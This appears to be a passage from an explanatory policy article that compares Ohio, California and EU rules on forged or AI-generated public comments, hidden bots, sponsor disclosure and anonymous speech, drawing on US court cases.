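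The rule took effect in January 2025, and the current version dates from that April (Register of Ohio, *Consent and solicitation of signature*, 2025). Before a business collects someone's name for a message, it must show them the message and disclose who wrote it, who will receive it and when the business will use the name. The person must then actively consent. Ticking a box to support reliable energy would not authorise a business to send a letter about a pipeline in that person's name months later.

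But the rule applies only to suppliers in consumer transactions, and a campaign group that gathers names through a free petition might argue that it isn't a supplier. The rule also doesn't help with the suspicious comments about Crossroads Solar if their authors invented the residents, because invented people can't consent. It specifies no penalty, although it is part of Ohio's consumer protection law, which the attorney general can enforce in court.

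No case under the rule appears to be public. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (August 2026), which summarizes reporting by Canary Media, says Ohio's regulators have done little to crack down.

Since 2011, it has been a crime in California to impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. A prosecutor could try to apply that law to forged comments, but would have to prove this intent as well as the forgery. The 22 officials who asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the air district campaigns wanted to know whose names the organisers had used without consent, who had paid, and whether anyone had broken state law, according to the Sierra Club. Investigators with legal powers could demand a platform's consent records and invoices. The district's five replies and a reporter's phone calls are no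 substitute for those documents. New York's attorney general used such powers after the net neutrality comments, and fined companies for impersonation without needing a law about AI.

### Hidden automation

#### California's bot law

California has required some bots to identify themselves since July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so encourage a purchase or influence "a vote in an election". Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under this section.

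California's bot law is poorly suited to comment campaigns. An air district board's vote or a council's vote on a bus lane isn't an election. A referendum on the lane would count as one, but the organiser could still avoid the law by keeping a person involved. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes the definition of a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Someone who pastes in 500 comments from a chatbot would probably fall outside this definition.

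A bill to amend the law passed the Assembly in 2025, but a Senate committee shelved it that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

#### SB 1159

The emails to the two air districts led to a different law, Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. It passed its final votes without opposition and will probably take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed this year.

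The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) amends seven sets of rules, including those on public records, local government meetings and environmental reviews, to specify that a "person" or "member of the public" does not include an AI system. Residents may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". One resident who sends 500 emails about a housing scheme would probably exceed that limit, but 500 residents who each send one AI-assisted letter would not.

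The most important part for synthetic participants is a separate ban on knowingly using AI to make it falsely appear that a natural person has contacted a government agency. The ban covers both invented people and the impersonation of real ones, and it applies whether or not there is an election.

The ban has large gaps. It names no penalty. It covers only contact with government, so an organiser can still fill a newspaper's comment section or a neighbourhood group with invented residents. It also requires proof that the organiser used AI, so somebody who forged 85 emails with a template would not have broken it. Nobody has proved AI use in the campaigns that prompted the ban. A ban on knowingly submitting a comment in a false name, by any method, would be easier to enforce, although it would need an exception for harmless pseudonyms.

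Agencies will get little technical help either. The law lets them use the detection tools that California requires large AI companies to provide. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, describes those tools as covering audio, images and video. The tools may help a council detect a fake caller on a video link, but they won't help with an email.

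The same analysis points out that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so the effect of the new definition is unclear. Some supporters also overstated the evidence. Associations of cities and counties wrote that "many" people had told the South Coast district they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names, but only three had. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) accurately describes the law's aim as making clear that public comments at local meetings must come from real people, but does not explain how a city clerk would check.

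#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's transparency duties extend beyond government. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Most of these duties took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment to the Act gave companies until December 2 to meet the marking requirement for systems already on the market.

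Another part of Article 50 requires whoever uses the system to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. A comment about a bus lane might qualify. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. An organiser who checks each draft could try to rely on that exception, though it would be awkward to claim responsibility for a comment signed by an invented neighbour. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a resident acting alone has no duty to disclose.

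Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's text, may be of little use in short comments because they need a reasonable amount of text to be detectable. An organiser can also remove a watermark by rewording the comment, or avoid it by using a downloadable model that doesn't add one. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model wrote the text, not whether a real resident chose to send it.

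### Hidden sponsors

| Law | Real name used without consent | Software posing as a person | Sponsor concealed from officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law (2019) | Not covered | Covered only for sales and elections | Not covered |
| California SB 1159 (2026) | Covered if the organiser used AI to contact government | Covered for contact with government | Not covered |
| Ohio signature rule (2025) | Covered for suppliers in consumer transactions | Not covered | Not covered; the supplier must tell only the signer who wrote the message |
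| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not covered | Partly covered | Not covered |

None of these laws would have revealed who paid for the emails the South Coast board received. A duty to disclose that fits more naturally in lobbying law, and US courts have long accepted the principle. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to disclose their funding, and interpreted it to cover pressure on Congress through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". The court reasoned that legislators need to know who is behind the pressure to judge it. A council could make the same argument about 500 letters on a bus lane, although a local rule would need its own legal basis.

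### Anonymous speech and the right to petition

Americans have a constitutional right to speak anonymously about politics. In one of the leading cases, *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous leaflets. The state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a local school tax in Westerville. A law requiring every commenter to publish a real name would face similar objections.

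Two groups opposed SB 1159 partly for this reason. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people can speak to a California council under an alias and without giving an address, so officials could hardly establish who was human without invading people's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an awkward resident an AI and then ignore their comment or records request. The coalition also worried, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that officials would have to interrogate people, which could scare others away.

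In June, the bill's author accepted amendments that protect residents who use AI for their own comments and add the ban on false representation. These answer part of the objection by directing the law at deception rather than AI-sounding prose. But the bill gives residents no way to contest an official's decision that they are a machine. Detectors and readers often misjudge short texts, so a council should let the person correct the mistake before it disregards a comment.

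Disclosure of sponsors raises fewer problems, since a company that pays for 20,000 emails has a weaker claim to secrecy than a nurse who criticises the local hospital. But some sponsors have good reasons to stay anonymous. A charity that helps tenants write to the council may have donors who fear their own landlords. A rule could exempt small donors and let larger ones ask for confidentiality if they can show a real risk of retaliation.

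US free speech law protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. But the leading opinion distinguished that law from bans on lying to the government about official business, which have a narrower purpose. SB 1159's ban on inventing residents resembles these bans. A law against invented personas in newspaper comments would be much harder to defend, and would threaten harmless pseudonyms too.

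A council that throws out a genuine letter because its author missed a confirmation email has also arguably kept that person from petitioning the government. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution doesn't oblige policymakers to listen to the public, but other laws often require them to consider comments. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Cabaldon presented SB 1159 as a defence of the right to petition, because floods of automated messages make real ones harder to hear. Both concerns are reasons to keep unconfirmed comments on file and exclude them only from the count.

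Residents will still bear some of the burden of verification. Someone who works nights or shares a phone may find even a confirmation link difficult, so councils should offer an alternative, such as confirming in person at a library. Councils can also save the stricter checks for unusual surges, such as 500 comments on an agenda item that would normally receive five.

### Organisers in another state or country

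A state can usually bring a case against an American company that deceives its residents, so state laws can reach many of the firms involved, including CiviClick in Washington and Consumer Energy Alliance in Houston. Pursuing a firm like the Istanbul company that sold access to the Malaysian platform would be much harder. At a hearing on an early version of SB 1159, Senator Roger Niello asked who would be accountable if an overseas group flooded a city with comments. According to a summary by Citizen Portal, Cabaldon replied, "There's nothing to enforce in the bill", and explained that it only clarified whom the existing laws were for. The ban that legislators added in June gives prosecutors a rule to apply, but no more power to reach someone abroad.

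The client who pays for a comment campaign is often easier to reach than the firm that runs it. A developer who wants planning permission has a name, an address and an application before the council. The council could require applicants to declare any comment campaign they have paid for, wherever the contractor is, and a false declaration could count against them under ordinary fraud rules. This wouldn't work for a foreign government that wants to stir up a local argument, because it has no application at stake.

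Public bodies can check senders without finding the organiser. If a council sends a letter to the address given on a comment and the resident denies writing the comment, staff can leave it out of the count.
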